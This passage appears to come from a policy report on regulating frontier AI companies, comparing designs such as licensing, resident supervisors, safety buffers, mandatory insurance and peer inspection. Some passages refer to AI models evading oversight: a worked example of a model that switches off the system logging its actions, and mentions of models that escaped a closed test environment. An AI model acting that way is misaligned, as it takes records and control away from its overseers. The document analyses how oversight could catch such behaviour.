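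Capture by information occurs when a regulator depends on the industry for its facts and so comes to see the problem as the industry describes it, even if nobody is paid. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

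In 2022, while the EU was writing the AI Act, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, and set separate duties for their providers. OpenAI may have been right, and other companies made the same argument, so the outcome alone is not evidence of regulatory capture.

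Officials can also favour an industry because they share its outlook, which the law professor James Kwak called "cultural capture". He argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis often came from the same circles as bankers and respected their expertise and success, which made the bankers' arguments seem like common sense. Bribery laws and limits on donations don't prevent cultural capture. It is also hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have found its case convincing.

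Opposing sides in AI policy accuse each other of regulatory capture. David Sacks, who worked as a technology investor before advising the White House, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that strict safety rules would burden Anthropic's smaller competitors. Sacks's critics say his own efforts to override state laws are a form of capture.

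### How much influence the industry has

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to study the question by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals too far ahead of others. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most.

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it (of 17) |
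| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda, or deciding which issues policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control over information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews show where informed people thought the pressure came from, but they cannot show how often it worked. Wei and colleagues also conducted them before the industry began spending heavily on elections. Still, most of the channels do not require anyone to give a politician money.

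The attempts to override state AI laws are a better test because their outcomes are clear. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but failed again in December. A year later, the state laws had still not been overridden.

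In the states, companies have been more successful at weakening bills than at stopping them. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. The RAISE Act lost its ban on some releases before New York's governor signed it. These results are consistent with the theory of capture, but also with governors worrying, without any pressure, about driving an important industry out of their states.

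On this evidence, the industry has influence but has not captured AI policy in general. Voters dislike AI companies, which limits how much influence their money can buy, and the companies do not all want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and competes with Leading the Future. The industry's influence may be greatest over technical details that voters never hear about, such as which tests a developer must run, but nobody has measured it there.

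### Why regulators should still listen

Companies sometimes ask for rules that would bind them. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it became law. This may be because a company that already tests its models carefully loses little from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. That explanation is simpler than a wish to burden rivals, which SB 53 does poorly because its main duties do not apply to smaller developers.

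Companies' support for regulation can be short-lived. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Companies may also support a rule in principle but oppose every bill that contains it, so their positions on actual bills are better evidence of their support than their general statements.

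Much of the expertise in frontier AI comes from the companies, and the Commission's scientific panel shows how hard it is to find experts without any connection to them. Most of its 60 members work in universities, but they also include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which now has a team inside OpenAI. Excluding such people would make the panel more independent but less knowledgeable. The Commission instead limits appointments to renewable terms of 24 months and publishes each member's declaration of interests.

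A regulator can also abuse its power. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with the group. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate free speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which Judge Lin called "unlawful retaliation", raises a similar concern.

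Vullo's alleged offer would have been possible because regulators have discretion over whom to punish. AI regulators need the same discretion to persuade companies before penalising them. Appeals, published reasons and a right to see the evidence reduce the risk of abuse, but they also give a company more chances to delay. The EU has accepted some risk of delay. Its rules for evaluating AI models, published on EUR-Lex, set out how the Commission must open and close proceedings that could end in a fine.

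### What staff and drafting can fix

More money and better-written laws would reduce all five limits, but by very different amounts.

| Limit | What staff or drafting could fix | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Access to models and raw test records, with software to search them | Dangers that neither the company nor the regulator recognises |
| Gaps in scope | An exemption that ends when a model becomes dangerous, whether or not it is on sale | Conduct that lawmakers did not foresee |
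| Slow rules | Powers that begin on the same day as the duties, and thresholds that officials can update | Time to gather evidence and hear objections |
| Paper compliance | Surprise inspections, and tests in realistic conditions | Harms too rare for anyone to measure directly |
| Influence over the rules | Published meetings, public research funding and waiting periods between jobs | The companies' expertise and their right to argue their case |

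The research exemption is the easiest to fix. Lawmakers could apply the Act's security and reporting duties once a training run passes a set size, while keeping small research projects exempt. This would require political agreement more than new knowledge. The one-year delay between the duties taking effect and their enforcement was also a drafting decision, and other legislatures can avoid it.

Staff shortages are harder to fix than the budget suggests, because the people a regulator needs are the ones developers pay best. Even so, the first few dozen experts probably make the most difference. A regulator with nobody who can read a test record has to take the company's word, but with 40 such people it can at least check a sample. Hiring another 400 would not help it find a danger that no existing test can detect.

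Paper compliance and influence are harder still to prevent, because companies adapt to each fix. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and lowered emissions while it ran. Once regulators tested cars on the road, a dishonest manufacturer had a reason to look for ways to cheat the road test too. Similarly, a ban on donations would make lobbying, research funding and job offers more valuable as ways to gain influence. Regulators can keep changing their tests and closing new channels of influence, but they would have to do this indefinitely and notice when an old method has stopped working.

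Better-written rules help least with harms that are both rare and severe. Regulators could measure Volkswagen's real emissions because every car produced some on every journey. But an AI developer's precautions against a catastrophe might fail only once, so years without an accident would not show whether the precautions had worked or the company had been lucky.

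## Regulatory designs suited to AI companies

If years without an accident are weak evidence of safety, a regulator cannot judge a frontier developer by its results. It has to influence how the company works before anything goes wrong. Several designs try to do this, most of them from industries such as banking, chemicals and nuclear power, where companies also know more than their regulators and the worst accidents are rare.

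### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a developer once it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Under entity-based regulation, the trigger is the kind of company it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest how such a law could work:

1. The law covers any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.
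2. The company's duties extend to everything it does at the frontier, including security, staff vetting and the internal use of models.
3. It reports at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour, and reports major decisions in between, whether or not it describes them as releasing a new model.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Similarly, an AI developer might create dangers that don't come from any one model, such as by letting a foreign government steal a training method or quietly abolishing an internal safety committee.

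Entity-based regulation mainly addresses gaps in the law's scope. The European Commission has to argue about whether escaped test models fall under the AI Act, whereas an entity-based law could cover a developer's internal tests from the start. It also avoids giving companies a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, which they would have if their duties began only when they found one.

A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. A more serious problem would arise if models well behind the frontier also became dangerous, because many of their makers would spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think entity-based rules would still be necessary then, but admit they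 have no very good answer for the smaller companies.

The trigger for regulation determines only which companies must comply. Lawmakers still have to choose the duties, which could range from publishing test results to undergoing continuous inspection, as nuclear plants do.

### Licences tied to computing power

A licence makes a developer get permission before it acts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how existing reporting duties could gradually become a licensing system:

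1. Before a very large training run, the developer gives the government a risk assessment. Later, it needs approval to begin.
2. It protects the model from theft, to standards that become stricter as models become more capable.
3. Data centres report how customers use their chips, and inspectors check the reports.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it.

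Developers that refused to take part in licensing could not assemble the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires. This would be a stronger threat than a fine, which a rich company could pay and carry on. Companies would no longer gain a head start by skipping a check, and the regulator would decide on a model before any customers depended on it. Licensing would do less to address commitments companies have already made, such as Anthropic's contracts for computing power.

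CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that computing power is an attractive trigger for regulation because officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily, and because it closely tracks capability among models of a given type. A high threshold also exempts small developers.

The weakness of these licences is that computing power may stop being a good guide to danger. Caputo (2025) points to growing evidence that progress no longer comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month. Belfield accepts that the case for the licences would be much weaker if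 capability stopped depending on computing power.

Officials can update a threshold, but they have to keep doing so. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

In 2026 the US government began to control model releases without a licensing law. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after release, then lifted them after informal negotiations. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the administration was blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A licensing law could require published criteria and allow appeals, but it would also give officials a permanent way to put pressure on companies they disliked.

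### Plans that companies write for themselves

Regulators usually tell companies either what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Management-based regulation instead requires each company to make its own plan for meeting a public goal. SB 53's safety frameworks are an example of such plans.

For decades, American meat plants have had to list the points where contamination could occur, set a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record their measurements. They also have to decide in advance what staff will do if a measurement falls outside the limit. Government inspectors check the plan and the records. An AI developer could do the same for each dangerous capability it tests for, deciding before a test which result would stop the project.

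Such rules keep up with changes in the technology, and they can also reduce inertia. Once a plan names the person responsible for each step, staff no longer have to argue for a safety test before every release.

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted plan-based rules that required factories to track their use of certain toxic chemicals and identify ways to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that releases fell more at plants under such rules than at other plants, and that the regulated plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Later summaries of the research put the additional fall at about 30% and report that the effect faded after about six years.

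This is encouraging because merely requiring factories to plan seems to have changed what they did. But the factories reported their own releases. Using less solvent also saves a factory money, so planning may have revealed savings that managers had overlooked. Extra safety tests rarely save an AI developer money. If the effect faded because factories had used up the cheap improvements, AI developers might run out of them sooner.

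Plan-based rules are most likely to fail through paper compliance, and an agency that cannot recognise a weak plan will approve it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They concluded that the rules can be effective, but that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and that "good management" is ambiguous.

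### Supervisors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They have free access to the site, and the commission reassigns them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Large banks also have on-site examiners.

Resident supervisors at a frontier developer would read raw test records, attend release meetings and question staff. They would report to a public agency that could order a halt. The company could not send them away, whereas Anthropic could send away METR's evaluators. Unlike a government representative on its board, they would not help run the company.

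Supervisors like these could give the regulator more information and reduce the failures caused by dividing work among departments. In the earlier example of a five-step correction, a supervisor who caught and fixed half of the failures at each step would raise the chance of overall success from 59% to 77%.

The supervisors would need the expertise to understand what they saw. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Placing ten at each of six developers would cost $60 million a year, which the industry could easily afford, but Congress does not normally let civil servants earn $1 million. Lower-paid supervisors might have to rely on the company's engineers to explain the evidence. This would make them vulnerable to information capture, which weakened aviation regulators' control over Boeing.

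### Safety buffers

Bank regulators require each bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. This capital buffer absorbs losses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the idea to models that developers use internally, with a buffer of precautions instead of money.

The size of the buffer would depend on how much damage a misaligned model could do, which Mehta estimates as:

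computing power × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Suppose a model scores 100 for computing power, 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach. Multiplying these gives a total of 8. If the developer connects the model to most of its research systems, raising reach to 0.6, the total becomes 48. The developer would then have to isolate the model more strictly, limit the tools it could use, slow its deployment or commission another audit.

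A developer would also need larger buffers for a model that behaved erratically or that experts had tested too little. Mehta would give less weight to tests in which the testers had limited access to the model. In his illustrative figures, an hour of typing questions into a model from outside counts as 12 minutes of testing with full access to its internals.

Buffers address inertia and racing. Precautions increase automatically when a model becomes riskier, so nobody has to argue for each one. Mehta would also tighten precautions across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on them.

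The strongest objection is that buffers reward a developer for hiding progress. A company gets lighter restrictions if it understates a model's autonomy, and it may also race to reach a milestone before stricter rules apply. In reply, Mehta mainly proposes raising requirements gradually, so that crossing a threshold brings no sudden burden, and auditing the scores and penalising false ones. A company would not benefit from avoiding tests, because a poorly tested model needs a larger buffer, but it might still benefit from concealing test results.

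Banks have exploited a similar weakness by using their own models to make their loans look safer. International rules now limit the benefit by counting a bank's risk as at least 72.5% of the standard method's figure, even if the bank's own calculation is lower. If an AI regulator copied this rule, and its standard method gave the model in the example a score of 48, the developer could not claim a score below 34.8.

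The scores would still be much less reliable than a bank's accounts. Mehta concedes that nobody can audit capability the way accountants audit a balance sheet, and that the numbers might create false assurance. A model in a closed test environment would have a reach close to zero, but the models that broke into Hugging Face started in one. Mehta would therefore assign highly capable models a minimum reach.

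### Mandatory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay in advance for some of the harm it might cause. The law would bar the company from operating without insurance, and an insurer would assess the risk, set a premium and attach conditions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, lists other ways insurers reduce losses, such as monitoring customers, funding safety research and lobbying for stricter rules.

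Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to someone else has less reason to prevent them. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's conditions and monitoring outweigh this effect. According to Trout, insurers have sometimes failed to achieve this, for instance by underpricing risks to win customers or by encouraging superficial compliance.

Insurance is attractive mainly because it can address the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, spending $1 billion to halve a 1% risk of catastrophe saved a developer with $100 billion of assets only $500 million in expected losses. If the developer had to carry insurance on top of those assets, halving the risk would also save the insurer an expected 0.5% of the amount insured, which it could pass on as a lower premium.

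| Amount insured | Expected saving for the insurer | Total saving, including the developer's $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | $500 million |
| $16 billion | $80 million | $580 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

The developer would need more than $100 billion of cover before lower premiums paid for the safety measure. American nuclear operators together have about $16 billion for an accident. With $16 billion of cover, a lower premium would not be enough, but the insurer could still make the measure a condition of the policy. A competing insurer might then win the customer by dropping the condition.

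Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned itself, because the risk would stay within the company.

Critics object that insurers cannot price a catastrophe that has never happened. American insurers, however, began covering nuclear plants in the 1950s with almost no accidents to learn from, although the government limited what they might have to pay. An insurer can also use engineers' judgement and require precautions even when it is unsure of the price. But a price that is far too low would make a dangerous project look safe, and no private insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that developers describe. The state would have to decide in advance who would bear the remaining losses.

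### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different role for private companies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic. In their system:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
3. Each developer has to choose one of them, pay it and obey its rules.
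4. The government checks the private regulators' work and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Private regulators would help most with slow rulemaking and missing information. They could pay engineers well and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of detecting danger. The government would only have to judge whether their methods worked.

These regulators might also compete to be lenient, since developers would choose and pay them, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Suppose a developer pays its regulator $50 million a year and threatens to leave after a strict decision. If the licence is worth $400 million to the regulator, the regulator will risk being lenient unless it thinks there is at least a 12.5% chance that the government will find out and withdraw the licence.

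Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to oversee the regulators. The government could add the safeguards from the Gujarat experiment, such as assigning developers to regulators at random. This would remove much of the competition for customers, but regulators could still compete on quality if the government gave more work to those with the best records.

The small number of frontier developers could also make a government hesitate to withdraw a private regulator's licence. If three private regulators each oversaw two developers, withdrawing one licence would leave a third of the industry without a regulator. The private regulators would know the government might hesitate, so a state agency would need to be ready to take over.

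### Peer inspection in nuclear power

Companies may also inspect one another. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American nuclear operators that one badly run plant could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, tells its story.

Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The institute keeps its reports from the public, which makes staff more willing to be frank. According to Rees, the institute's president revealed each company's grade to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades.

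Each operator had three reasons to care about the others' plants:

- Another accident could turn the public against nuclear power and lead officials to close or restrict every plant.
- Federal law makes all operators share the cost of a major accident. Under current rules, an operator may have to pay about $166 million per reactor for a disaster at somebody else's plant.
- Most operators were local monopolies in 1979, so they could share what they knew without losing customers to each other.

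Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. These improvements were not all due to the institute, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience. Moreover, output measures a plant's reliability, which does not guarantee its safety.

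The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator was important, because the company that ran it was able to ignore its peers until the regulator stopped it from operating. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment, and early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired.

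Both the institute and the commission can also fail to catch a danger in time, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

Peer programmes without sanctions have done worse. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members promised to improve but faced little risk of punishment if they did not. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental record more slowly than other chemical companies. Poor performers may have joined to benefit from the other members' reputation.

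### Would AI developers police each other?

An accident at one AI developer can harm the others. After the Hugging Face breach, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and other leading developers about their security. But developers also compete for customers, so a rival's accident can bring them business. Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a developer €10 billion through new restrictions and bring it €4 billion in business from the rival's customers. The developer would lose €6 billion overall, so an inspection that cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point would be worth €60 million to it. If it expected to gain €12 billion from those customers instead, it would have no financial reason to help prevent the accident.

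Rivals can also use inspections to learn each other's secrets, so Thomas proposes a permanent body with its own staff. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Thomas's version would have these features:

- Every frontier developer has to obey its rules, and domestic developers help to elect its board.
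- Independent members outnumber the industry's by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
- A levy on companies that supply computing power pays for it, so no developer controls its budget.
- Its staff examine developers' work throughout a model's life, including models that stay inside the company.
- A federal agency approves its rules and can write a rule itself if the body misses a deadline.

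Thomas argues that competition would help a self-regulatory body enforce its rules, because members want their rivals scrutinised. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will benefit when the body enforces it. This works only if members don't agree to be lenient with each other. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

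In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the Trump administration was considering this model, with plans for an independent regulator with industry input. The government circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". He said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump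 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

So far the accord resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute. Its main promises concern each company's own auditors and directors, and a company that breaks them faces no set penalty. The text mentions that lawmakers might later make the steps law, which would bring the accord closer to the nuclear model.

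### One fault under three designs

Suppose an engineer finds that a model sometimes switches off the system that records its actions. The developer already uses the model for internal research and plans to release it in six weeks. The table compares what would happen under three of the designs if each were the only one in force.

| | Plan-based rules | Resident supervision | Mandatory insurance |
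| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must do | Follow its plan, which says to suspend the model until a second team has tested a repair | Give the supervisors its records and obey any order from their agency | Tell the insurer about the change in risk, as its policy requires |
| Who learns of the fault | Safety staff and executives, then the regulator if the law requires a report | Safety staff, executives and the supervisors, who tell their agency | Safety staff and executives, then the insurer's engineers |
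| Who can stop work | Executives | Executives or the agency | Executives directly; the insurer by suspending cover, without which the developer may not operate |

The three designs lead to similar results if the executives agree that the fault is serious, but different results if they want to keep using the model.

Under plan-based rules, the developer could argue that its plan covers only attempts to escape, and that switching off a recording system is not one. The regulator might disagree, but it may not hear of the fault for weeks. It could then punish the developer for departing from its plan, but by then the model might have worked for weeks without a complete record.

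A resident supervisor could see the engineer's report within a day or two and ask why the model was still running. The agency could suspend the model while experts investigated. This is the fastest of the three routes, but it depends on the supervisor recognising which of hundreds of reports matters.

With mandatory insurance, the executives would have to decide whether to tell the insurer about the fault. Reporting it would raise the premium, but the company could lose its cover if it hid the fault and the insurer found out. The law should make the insurer pay the victims anyway and recover the money from the company, because otherwise the victims would suffer for the developer's silence. The insurer would also have little reason to worry about damage beyond the policy's limit.

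The designs would work better together. The plan would specify when to suspend the model, the supervisor would check that the developer had done so, and the insurer would make ignoring the plan expensive. They would help only if the engineer, a supervisor or an insurer's engineer noticed the gap in the records.

### Who can afford to comply

All of these designs have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. Large developers might welcome the rules for that reason. If the rules drove out smaller competitors, users would also have fewer substitutes, which would make it harder to withdraw a dangerous product.

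A high spending threshold answers much of this objection. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI development can afford $50 million, and one that spends less would be exempt. Mehta would also scale requirements to a developer's capability and give smaller developers grants and free compliance software. A single threshold still gives a company that spends $990 million a reason to stop growing, so lawmakers could phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion.

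The objection that regulation burdens new companies more than established ones is strongest against insurance and licensing. A new company without a safety record might pay a much higher premium than an established one, and it could run out of money while waiting for a licence. Regulators could set deadlines for their decisions, but they should not grant a licence automatically when they miss a deadline, because that would reward a developer for submitting evidence too complicated to review in time.

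### Matching designs to causes

The choice of design depends on why companies resist. If the cause is mostly inertia, the regulator needs someone inside the company to make sure changes happen. If the company's defiance is calculated, the regulator needs the power to stop work or make it much more expensive. Under any of these designs, withdrawing a product is painful once people depend on it. Licences and resident supervisors come closest to avoiding that problem because they allow the regulator to act before the release.

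| Design | Causes of resistance it addresses best | What would make it fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity-based regulation | Gaps in the law's scope; reluctance to look for danger | Dangerous models from companies below the trigger |
| Licences tied to computing power | Profit from acting first and paying later; users' dependence on released products | Capability that no longer depends on computing power |
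| Plan-based rules | Inertia; rules that go out of date | Weak plans that the regulator cannot recognise |
| Resident supervisors | Missing information; work divided among departments | Supervisors who lack expertise or become too close to staff |
| Safety buffers | Racing; routines that leave no time for precautions | Scores that developers can manipulate |
| Mandatory insurance | Harm larger than the company's assets | Cover that is too small, or insurers that compete by dropping conditions |
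| Licensed private regulators | Slow rules; the state's lack of expertise | Regulators that compete to be lenient |
| Peer inspection | Indifference to rivals' risks; poor sharing of safety knowledge | Companies that gain from a rival's accident, or no public regulator behind the inspectors |
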